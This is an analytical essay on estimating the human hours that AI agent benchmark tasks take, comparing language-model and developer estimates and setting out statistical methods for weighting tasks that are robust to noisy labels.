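In November 2025 Anthropic compared estimates from its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the time that developers had logged on 1,000 Jira tickets from open-source projects. The prompt contained only the title and description of each ticket, except in one version of the test, which added ten other tickets with their true times.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with tracked time | r_log | Variation in log time accounted for |
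|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten timed examples | 0.39 | 0.48 | 23% |

The developers' figures measure the quality of ordinary ticket estimates, so a tester who copies estimates from a tracker gets labels of about this quality. The developers' r_log is well below the roughly 0.84 at Software in Partnership. The estimators there all worked in one organisation, while Anthropic's tickets came from many projects with different estimating habits.

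Anthropic concluded that Claude was only slightly worse than the developers. That is true of the rank correlation (0.44 against 0.50) but not of r_log (0.46 against 0.67). r_log matters more for hour weights, because they depend on how much longer one task is than another. If log times and log estimates were jointly normal, these r_log values would correspond to rank correlations of 0.44 for Claude, which matches its actual result, and 0.65 for the developers, which is well above theirs. The developers' advantage probably came mostly from a minority of very long or very short tickets that they recognised and Claude did not. The very long tickets dominate a weighted score.

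The comparison may also overstate the developers' accuracy. They could see their own estimates while working and logging their hours, and logged time tends to drift towards the estimate. Claude's estimates had no such effect on the logged hours.

Claude's estimates were much more compressed than the developers'. They were too high for short tickets and too low for long ones, and were more often too high overall. If they varied no more widely than the tracked times, an r_log of 0.46 means that they rose in proportion to tracked time raised to a power of at most 0.46. In the ten-task suite, agent A solves the eight shortest tasks, and agent B solves the five shortest and the 40-hour one. A power of 0.46 would raise A's weighted score from 29% to 57% and lower B's from 59% to 53%, putting the weaker agent ahead. The real effect is probably smaller, because some tickets took long through bad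 luck rather than size, which no estimator could have predicted.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, and it did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4. Newer models may compress their estimates less, but the evidence comes from agents forecasting their own running time, not engineer hours. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long they would need for 222 tasks, then measured how long they took. Forecasts scaled with actual running time to the power of 0.89 for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.12 for GPT-6 Astra, so there was little compression. The forecasts were still typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

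OpenAI estimates how long requests to Codex, its coding agent, would take an experienced person. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users who submitted at least one request estimated to take more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. They checked this kind of estimate on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and found a correlation of 0.65 with recorded solve times.

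A contest problem states everything the solver needs, whereas a ticket often assumes knowledge of the project. The higher correlation on contest problems may therefore mean that missing context made Claude's estimates worse on the Jira tickets. However, the contest problems and their difficulty ratings are public, so they may have been in Claude's training data.

### Estimates from an agent's finished work

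METR's transcript judge, published in February 2026, used much more information than a ticket contains. Seven METR staff had produced 5,305 transcripts in January while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions in each session and kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would have needed to produce the successful output. METR instructed it to exclude failed or abandoned work, agent setup, and fixes for bugs the agent had introduced.

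METR checked the judge against human estimates for 34 sessions. Four staff members labelled 26 of their own sessions, and one person labelled eight more using only the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's r_log was 0.83, and its estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, with some larger misses. The 95% interval for r_log is about 0.68 to 0.91 if the labels are independent, but they came from at most five people, so the real uncertainty is larger.

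Most of the judge's time estimates were too high. METR suggests several reasons, some of which would not affect a task suite. The judge counted a session as a success if the user left without complaining, and it read each transcript separately, so it could count the same work again when someone retried it in a new session. In a suite, tests decide whether the work succeeded, and each task appears once. Another reason, which would also apply to a suite, is that METR's staff specialise in the work they do and finish it faster than the generic engineer in the prompt. The judge was therefore estimating that engineer's hours, while the staff were estimating their own.

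Cognition's estimator, published in June 2026, is an agent that reads the whole session of another agent, Devin, including the user's messages, the code and the commands Devin ran, along with information about the codebase. Cognition asked 126 customers' engineers how long the work in 258 of their sessions would have taken without Devin. It used 25 of these sessions to develop the prompts and tested the estimator on the other 233, where r_log was 0.74.

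The raw estimates were about half of what the engineers reported. Cognition fitted a correction in which m is the model's figure and h the corrected one:

h = 2.28 × m^0.923

Simply multiplying the estimates by 2.08 worked almost as well. About half of the corrected estimates were within a factor of two of the engineer's figure. The engineers' hours still added up to 1.4 times the corrected total, because a correction that is right for the typical session understates the sum.

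Cognition sells Devin, and higher estimates of engineer hours make Devin look more valuable. The engineers knew they were talking to Cognition, and those who chose to answer may have been the more enthusiastic users. The correction doubled the hours to match their answers, so the estimator now includes any exaggeration in those answers. Cognition also kept the estimates lower by leaving the 1.4-fold gap in the totals uncorrected and by assuming that the human engineer already has all the skills a task needs, although part of Devin's appeal is that it lets people work outside their own field.

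METR's raw figures were too high and Cognition's were too low, although both compared a model with people who knew the work. How high a model's estimates run evidently depends on the model, the instructions and the people in the comparison. For hour weights, the overall level matters less than the order and ratios of the estimates, and the models did better on those.

### What agreement with people's guesses is worth

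Neither METR nor Cognition timed anyone doing the work by hand, so the model's estimates may agree with people's estimates because both are wrong in the same way.

Annotators who have seen the fix may make the mistake of judging a task by its solution. A session shows where the bug was, so neither a person reviewing it nor a model reading it has to look for the bug.

METR's first randomised trial gives a rough idea of how far off developers' guesses about unaided time can be. Developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%. Their belief implies that the issues would have taken 1.25 times as long without AI, but the true figure was about 0.84, so their implied figure was about 1.5 times the true one. They gave one belief about speed rather than an estimate for each task, but METR and Cognition used the same kind of judgement as their reference. A model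 could match such judgements perfectly and still overestimate the hours by about half.

Noise in the human figures has the opposite effect. If engineers guess inconsistently, even a perfect model would disagree with them, and r_log would make the model look worse than it is. Much of this noise in Cognition's data seems to come from differences between people. Roughly half of the disagreement remaining after the correction was between users rather than between one user's sessions. Some engineers estimated higher than the model on most of their sessions, and others estimated lower. Cognition attributes this partly to how people estimate and partly to real differences in speed.

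Suppose one engineer's estimates are always double the model's and another's are always half. The model's estimates are then off by a factor of two from each engineer's on every task. Used as weights for a suite, however, they give the same score as either engineer's, because each engineer differs from the model by a constant factor.

Cognition's total sigma is about 1.03, and by its more exact figure, 58% of the disagreement is between users. As a rough calculation, removing that share leaves a sigma of about 0.67 within one user's sessions. By the formula for equally long tasks, 100 tasks with labels at that sigma are equivalent to 64 with perfect labels, compared with 35 at a sigma of 1.03. The split is uncertain because there were only about two sessions per user. The users also worked at different companies. If some estimated higher because their code was harder to work with, the model's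 estimates left out a real difference in hours and would give the wrong weights in a suite that draws on several codebases.

### How the question changes the answer

Anthropic tested whether Claude's estimates depended on the wording of the prompt. It ran each version of the prompt on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. In one version, Claude estimated the time for "an employee with appropriate skills", and in another for a competent "human worker". Estimates from different versions had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a log scale.

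Claude's estimates agreed much better with each other than with tracked time. This limits how much a tester can gain by rewording the prompt and averaging the estimates. If Claude were as consistent on the Jira tickets as it was on the conversations, averaging over any number of wordings would raise its r_log from 0.46 to at most about 0.48. A panel of different models may add little more. Epoch AI's three judges agreed closely on the order of the pull requests, which suggests that they mostly used the same clues in the same way, so taking their median removes few of the errors they share.

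The wording of the question also changes the size of the estimates. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied the question across 4,100 fresh sessions with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no tools.

| Change in the question | Effect on Fable 5 | Effect on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the verbs "complete" and "finish" | 11% | 7% |
| "A human expert" for "a skilled human professional" | 3% higher | 3% lower |
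| A skilled human professional rather than the model itself | about 4 times longer | about 3 times longer |

The first two changes are small next to the other errors, and a tester who keeps one wording for the whole suite avoids most of their effect. The effect of the third depends on the length of the task. The models estimated that they would need about as long as a person on short tasks but would be roughly ten times faster on the longest. A tester who asks only how long a task "will take", without naming a person, could therefore get an estimate of the model's own time. This would severely compress the weights, with long tasks losing up to nine tenths of their weight relative to short ones.

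The exception was desktop work that requires clicking through a graphical interface, for which both models estimated less time for a human expert than for an agent. The same ambiguous prompt would therefore shift weight from coding tasks to desktop tasks in a suite that includes both.

When asked how long a skilled professional would take, the models occasionally named the program's original author instead. For a reimplementation of LuaJIT, a fast compiler for the Lua programming language, Fable 5 estimated 240,000 minutes for a human and Sol 250,000, or about 4,000 hours each. These estimates are within 5% of each other even though the models come from rival companies, but both models may have drawn on the same public history of the project. Rewriting a finished program, with the original at hand to test against, is a different job from working out how to build it the first time.

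### Examples in the prompt

Showing the model ten tasks with known times, which should give it a sense of the project's scale, hardly improved its estimates in Anthropic's Jira test. The r_log rose from 0.46 to 0.48, while the rank correlation fell from 0.44 to 0.39. With 1,000 tickets, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so both changes could be mostly chance. The gain was similarly modest for story points, where five example tickets from the project raised the best models' rank correlations only to about 0.45.

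Ten example tickets are a small sample when each one's time is noisy. A ticket that took nine hours because its developer got stuck might lead the model to overestimate similar tickets. Examples would probably help most when the model's estimates are all off by the same factor, which is the error that matters least for weights.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) compared its method, which infers a task's length from agents' results, with estimates from two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both models had trouble even though their prompts included the full description of each task, some background and reference points across the expected range of difficulty.

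On SWE-bench Verified, the models' estimates covered too narrow a range and barely separated the longer time bins. Some of the narrowness may come from the annotators' labels used as the reference, which METR's timings suggest are too low for the easiest tasks. An estimate of half an hour for such a task would disagree with the label but be close to the measured time. The labels are a less likely explanation for the failure to separate one-hour tasks from four-hour tasks, since METR's two timed tasks from the one-to-four-hour bin took about as long as their labels implied.

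Cybench, a set of security contest challenges, has recorded human times. The models ranked its tasks roughly correctly by length but consistently overestimated the times. Part of the excess arises because Liu and colleagues asked for an expert's time, while the recorded time is that of the fastest entrant, and an expert who is not the fastest would need longer. If the excess is a constant factor, it would not affect the weights.

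### What the model should read

Estimators seem to do better with more information. Cognition found that the number of changed lines accounted for 27% of the variation in the engineers' log hours, compared with 54% for the full estimator. An estimator given only the agent's edits fell in between. Cognition attributes this to the effort that goes into investigation and diagnosis, much of which appears in the session record but not in the final code.

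A tester can't simply copy this approach, though. Sessions exist only for tasks that some agent has attempted, and they show how the agent fared. If an agent solves a task in a few steps, the judge may rate it as easy for a person too and give it too little weight. The judge may also give too much weight to a task that was hard only for that agent. Label errors would then depend on the agents' successes, and a larger suite would not average them out. The risk is greatest if the judge reads sessions from the agents that the suite is meant to rank.

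The original fix, which most suites already have, avoids this problem. Epoch AI gave its judges the merged change's description, the line counts for each file and a sample of the code. To test whether the judges needed more, Epoch AI repeated 20 estimates with the models set to think for longer, which changed the median estimate by 10.1%. Then adding file-reading tools and access to the whole change made a median difference of zero. These results show that the estimates are stable, but Epoch AI had no measured times to check their accuracy.

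A finished change can also mislead a judge about who did the work and when. Epoch AI removed six pull requests that brought in code written elsewhere or restored code that the team had merged and later taken out. A judge that sees one change at a time would count all that code as new work. A suite has the same problem if one of its tasks comes from a commit that copied in an outside library.

The bigger limitation, which OpenAI's annotators shared, is that a model that has read the fix can't easily estimate how long it took to find. The discussion on the original ticket records some of that search, but it may also contain anchors, such as an old estimate, that could influence a model as readily as a person.

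## Weighting methods that limit the effect of bad estimates

A tester usually has one noisy estimate per task, whether from a developer, an annotator or a language model, and cannot tell which estimates are wrong. Several methods limit the effect of these errors, and each deals with a different kind. The examples use the ten-task suite, whose tasks take 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 8, 16 and 40 hours. Agent A solves all but the two longest tasks, and agent B solves the five shortest and the 40-hour one. Weighted by true hours, B leads by 59% to 29%. An error of the size METR measured (a sigma of 1.05) in the 40-hour label alone puts A ahead 19% of the time.

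### Averaging several estimates

Averaging independent estimates reduces sigma, just as averaging baselines does. The geometric mean of four estimates, each with a sigma of 1.05, has a sigma of 0.53, so 80% of the labels lie within a factor of two of the true time instead of a factor of four. In the ten-task suite, the chance that an error in the 40-hour label puts A ahead falls from 19% to 4%.

Averaging estimates works only if the estimators err independently. In an article for InfoQ, Jørgensen calls this the key condition and says the sources should differ in expertise, background and estimation process. Annotators are unlikely to meet it if one company recruited them, trained them on the same examples and showed them the same fix. Disagreement like that among the seven Norwegian consultants would account for only about 40% of METR's error variance. If the other 60% comes from errors that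 all estimators share, averaging four estimates lowers sigma only to 0.88, and A still comes out ahead 15% of the time. Even averaging a hundred would not get sigma below about 0.8.

Shared errors can be much larger than the disagreement among estimators suggests. Fourteen project leaders who estimated one project in 1990 gave an average of 28 person-months, but the project had taken eight, according to Jørgensen's 2007 review, *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*. If the leaders had overestimated every project by the same factor, the error would cancel in a weighted score, but their estimates alone would not show whether they had.

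A formula, such as a regression on the size of the change, can give a more independent second opinion. In Jørgensen's review, experts were more accurate on average in ten studies and models in six. Four studies also tested combinations, which did about as well as the best single method. In one of them, a simple average of an expert's estimate, a regression and a comparison with past cases missed by a total of 214 hours on one set of 26 tasks and 226 on another. The regression alone missed by 241 and 223, and the experts by 296 and 410. The researchers found no rule for predicting which method would do best on a given task, which is a good reason to average. Models fitted to the organisation's own data did better, so a formula from elsewhere may add little.

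Choosing estimators by their record helps somewhat. Jørgensen reports a correlation of 0.40 between past and future accuracy among 20 software professionals with similar backgrounds. Using past errors to pick the more over-optimistic of two people would be right 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Rules for discarding outliers can also remove ordinary estimates. Zhou and colleagues used three expert estimates to price most of their office tasks. They dropped the highest or lowest estimate if its gap to the middle one was at least twice the other gap, and averaged the remaining two. But three estimates from the same normal distribution meet that condition about 64% of the time, so the rule usually drops one even when none is unusual. The median protects against a wild guess without this problem.

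### Timing a random subsample

Timing some of the tasks can reveal an error that all estimators share, which averaging cannot remove. The tester picks a random sample, pays people to do those tasks and fits a line that predicts the logarithm of the measured time from the logarithm of the label. The predicted times replace the labels of the untimed tasks. This corrects any average tendency to estimate long tasks differently from short ones. If the sample is large enough for a separate line per profession or codebase, it also corrects differences between those groups. It does not correct the error on an individual task, such as when a bug is much harder to find than it looks.

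The curve that Jones and Cullum fitted to thousands of Software in Partnership's tasks turns a 40-hour label into about 27 hours. A correction fitted to a small sample is much less certain. Suppose the true times have a spread of 1.5 on the natural-log scale, the labels have classical error with a sigma of 1.05, and the tester times 30 tasks with one person each. The correct exponent is 0.67, but the fitted one could easily be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.90. With exponents in that range applied to the ten-task suite's labels, A's score could be anywhere from 34% to 58%. Timing 100 tasks would roughly halve the uncertainty in the exponent.

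Testers can time more of the tasks with long labels, which makes the line more precise without biasing it, because the line predicts times from labels. But if they leave out tasks that took too long, such as the hardest ones that baseliners gave up on, the corrected weights for long tasks will be too low.

The timing check in APEX-Agents was large enough to fit such a line, but its task-by-task figures would have to be published first.

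A tester who can time only one task should choose the one with the largest label. One successful baseline for the 40-hour task has a sigma of 0.78 and lowers the chance of a wrong ranking from 19% to 12%. Two baselines lower it to 5% but take around 80 hours of an engineer's time.

### Shrinking noisy labels

Shrinkage counters classical error. It moves every label toward the suite's typical length, m, and moves it further when the labels are noisier:

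shrunk label = m × (label / m)^k, where k = s² / (s² + sigma²)

Here s is the spread of the true times on the log scale. The tester cannot observe s directly, but can estimate s² by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the log labels. If the labels have a spread of 1.83 and sigma is 1.05, s is 1.5 and k is 0.67. In a suite centred on four hours, a 40-hour label then falls to about 19 hours, and a 24-minute label rises to about 51 minutes.

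When every label is equally noisy, m cancels in the weighted score, and shrinkage just raises each label to the power k. If the hours in the ten-task suite were equally noisy labels, the best guess for A's score would be 45% instead of 29%, and for B's 54% instead of 59%. In a suite that mixes estimates and baselines, shrinkage should change the lengths of timed tasks less. A 40-hour length shrinks to about 24 hours if it comes from one baseline and to about 30 hours if it comes from two.

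Shrinkage makes estimates worse if the estimators have already applied it, as Jørgensen, Indahl and Sjøberg found that professionals do to some extent. Suppose an annotator first thinks of 40 hours, but allows for the uncertainty and writes down 19. That is already the best guess, and a tester who shrinks it again gets 11. The formula assumes a particular kind of error, so the tester has to time a subsample of tasks to find out whether the labels have already been shrunk. If measured times rise in proportion to the labels, the exponent relating them is about 1 and the labels need no shrinking. If the exponent is above 1, the estimators have compressed too much and the tester should stretch the labels.

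### Bins, caps and flatter weights

Other methods leave the labels alone and reduce how much the score depends on them. The table applies several to the ten-task suite.

| Weights | Agent A | Agent B | Effective number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 29% | 59% | 3.2 |
| Three bins, weighted 1, 4 and 16 | 35% | 43% | 4.2 |
| Hours, capped at 16 | 42% | 42% | 4.9 |
| Hours, capped at 8 | 59% | 38% | 6.5 |
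| Square root of hours | 55% | 53% | 6.7 |
| Logarithm of (1 + hours) | 60% | 49% | 7.4 |
| Equal weights | 80% | 60% | 10 |

The bins cover tasks of up to two hours, two to eight hours, and more than eight hours. They are quick to fill in and avoid false precision, but they do not make the estimates more accurate. With a sigma of 1.05, an annotator would put a four-hour task in the wrong bin about half the time, and its weight would then be off by a factor of four. Most of the gain in stability comes from the top bin, which caps the weights.

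A cap on task weights is the most direct protection against a single bad label. Capping GDPval's 605-hour task at 100 hours would reduce its share of that suite's hours from 5% to about 1% and raise the effective number of tasks from about 144 to more than 200. However, a cap gives all tasks above it the same weight. With an eight-hour cap, an agent that can do a 40-hour project gets no more credit than one that can do an eight-hour project, although the tester may have wanted to measure that difference.

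Taking the square root of each estimate halves every log error, which lowers sigma from 1.05 to 0.53, as averaging four independent estimators would. But it also halves the real differences on the log scale, so a 40-hour task counts 6.3 times as much as a one-hour task instead of 40 times, and the score no longer measures the share of the work that an agent can do. METR uses a square root for a related problem, which is that some of its tasks come in families of similar ones. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the family's size, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones.

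If every label is wrong by the same factor, the error cancels when tasks are weighted by hours, but not when the weights are capped or logarithmic. For example, when labels are three times too high, a cap of eight hours affects every task that really takes more than two hours and 40 minutes. Logarithmic weights also depend on the unit, so A scores 60% when the formula uses hours and 73% when it uses minutes. Square-root weights avoid these problems because a constant factor still cancels.

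Some scoring formulas concentrate the weight on a few tasks, whatever the labels are. SWE-fficiency, a suite in which agents make existing code run faster, combines its 498 results with a harmonic mean, which gives values near zero a very large influence. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the ten lowest-scoring tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the score's weight, depending on the agent. One task carried 33.6% of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's score. Publishing the largest task's share of the weight, which is 51% in the ten-task suite, would be an easy way to warn readers about this.

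### Fixing the weights before running agents

The table also shows why testers should choose the weighting method before seeing the results. B wins when tasks are weighted by hours, A wins with a cap of eight, and the two tie with a cap of 16. A tester who chose afterward could give a respectable reason for a method that favors either one, perhaps without noticing that the results had influenced the choice.

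Fixing the weights in advance means recording the labels, any cap or correction, and the rule for unlabeled tasks before any agent attempts the suite. This prevents an agent's success or failure from influencing annotators' hour estimates. It does not correct compression, or the underestimates annotators make because they have read the fix for a bug.

Some labels will turn out to be plainly wrong. Correcting only those that someone questions risks bias, because people are more likely to question a label that hurts their favourite agent. It is better to review all tasks of the same kind, issue a new version of the weights, and publish every agent's score under both versions.

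### Publishing how much the weights matter

Even when weights are well chosen, a report should include scores under other weightings. Zhou and colleagues publish a price-weighted score next to the plain and time-weighted ones, so readers can see which conclusions hold under all three. Qwen3.7-Plus also leads when tasks are weighted by price, but MiniMax M3, which is third when they are weighted by hours, comes last.

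An interval shows how much errors in the labels could change the score. The tester multiplies every label by a random factor from the error distribution, recalculates the score, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the results. For the ten-task suite with a sigma of 1.05, the interval for A runs from under 10% to over 70%. Applying the same random factors to both agents and counting how often each one leads gives a more useful comparison. B leads in only about 70% of the redraws, despite a 30-point lead on the original labels.

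The redraws should centre on the labels if the true times scatter around them, as with Berkson error. With classical error, they should centre on the shrunk labels and use a smaller sigma, 0.86 in the example with a spread of 1.5. People who label several tasks also make errors that those tasks share, like the Cognition customers who estimated consistently higher than others, so the redraws need a common random factor for each person as well as a separate one for each label.

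The size of the random factors should come from measured errors, not the annotators' own ranges. According to Jørgensen's review, when software professionals give a range they are 90% sure of, it contains the actual effort only 60–70% of the time. If errors are normal on the log scale, such ranges would need to be about 1.8 times as wide on that scale to reach 90%. Redrawing misses any compression that affects the whole suite, so it makes sense to also publish the score with the labels raised to powers somewhat below and above one.

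### Inferring hours from agents' results

*BRIDGE*, by Liu and colleagues, avoids asking anyone for an estimate. It infers how hard each task is from which AI models solved it, and converts that difficulty into human hours. The first step uses item response theory, a method from educational testing:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues fitted all three to results from several suites at once. Then they plotted b against the logarithm of human time for METR's 170 tasks and found a straight line that accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as many human hours. With this line, they could predict human times for tasks that nobody had timed.

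On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions matched the annotators' time bins better than predictions from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did. On Cybench, a suite of security challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human time. That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation. If both figures refer to log times with normal errors, the recorded times varied so little that predicting the same typical time for every task would have put about 81% within a factor of two. Liu and colleagues also left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because the method cannot place them reliably. Those tasks are likely to matter most in a suite weighted by hours.

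In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) repeated the calibration with a simpler version of the model on 1,676 tasks with human times and found a rank correlation of only about 0.42. Their average error on the log scale was 0.86, which implies a sigma of about 1.07 if the errors are normal. Hours inferred this way would then be about as noisy as one METR researcher's guess. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, which helps explain why the original fit looked so much better.

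A task can be hard for models for reasons unrelated to how many hours it takes a person. Krsteski and Meyer list feasibility, strict tests, familiarity and noise among the factors that can affect fitted difficulty. One SWE-bench Verified task that OpenAI had flagged for missing information had a success rate of 9% and ranked among the hardest tenth of the suite. *BRIDGE* would rate it as a long task, although the real obstacle is the incomplete description. Similarly, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that difficulty derived from models' correct answers matched human difficulty poorly on student test questions, and that questions people find hard are often trivial for models.

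Using these hours to score models is also circular. Suppose two tasks both take a person four hours, but the models in the fitted data solve the first more often, so the fit rates the second as one unit harder. The second task then gets 69% of the weight. An agent with the same strengths as those models solves only the first and scores 31%, while an agent with the opposite strengths solves only the second and scores 69%. If the tasks were weighted by true hours, both agents would score 50%. The weights would also change whenever someone added new models to the data.

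Liu and colleagues showed that randomly removing half of the results barely changes the difficulties. This suggests that the method tolerates missing data, but it does not test the effect of removing all of one company's models, which may share the same strengths. A tester who uses the method for weights should at least fit it to older models that are not in the ranking, then keep the resulting weights fixed. Predicting difficulty from a task's text would avoid running agents, but Krsteski and Meyer's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the fitted difficulty on suites not used to train the predictor.

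A safer use for inferred hours is to find suspicious labels. If annotators say a task takes 20 minutes and *BRIDGE* estimates eight hours, either the label or the task may be faulty, and the tester can have someone time the task.

### The case for equal weights

Because hour weights can go wrong in many ways, a tester might weight all tasks equally instead. Equal weights need no estimates, leave nothing to adjust after the results are in, and make the best use of a small suite.

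Equal weights can be closer to the true hours than estimates are. A plain pass rate in effect gives every task the same label, so its error on each task is the distance between that task's length and the typical length. The sigma of those errors is the spread of the true times. If that spread is below 1.05, METR's sigma for single estimates, equal labels are more accurate. In the ten-task suite the spread is about 1.2, so estimates would be only slightly closer. The same is true of SWE-bench Verified if METR's figures for its bins are right. Estimates have a clear advantage only in suites whose tasks range from minutes to weeks.

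Equal weights, however, have a systematic error. They always give too much weight to short tasks, which are mostly the ones that agents solve. Random label errors raise A's score from 29% to an average of about 36%, while equal weights raise it to 80%. Labels properly shrunk partway toward equal weights are more accurate than either raw labels or equal weights, provided the tester knows roughly how noisy the labels are.

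Nor does a pass rate avoid a judgement about value. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, point out that a uniform average implicitly treats every test item as equally valuable. They model a benchmark as an incentive, since AI companies put effort into whatever raises their scores. In the simplest case, with one item, the best weight is:

weight = x × w / (x + r × v)

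Here w is the task's value to society, x is how easily effort improves the result, v is the random variation in the result, and r is how much the company dislikes risk. Even someone who knew the true value of every task should therefore give less weight to tasks with erratic results. If r × v equals x, the task's weight is half its value. This reduction accounts for variation in the AI model's performance, so it is in addition to any correction for noisy hour estimates.

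Hours are only one possible measure of value. A five-minute security fix can be worth more than a week of routine work, and an accurate estimate of hours would not show this. *Work Agents* treats task weights as a way to state how much each task is worth, but cautions that the resulting scores still measure performance, not economic return. A pass rate is enough to show how many of the tasks an agent can do, but a tester who wants to know how much of the work it can do needs some measure of task length and has to accept the uncertainty that comes with it.
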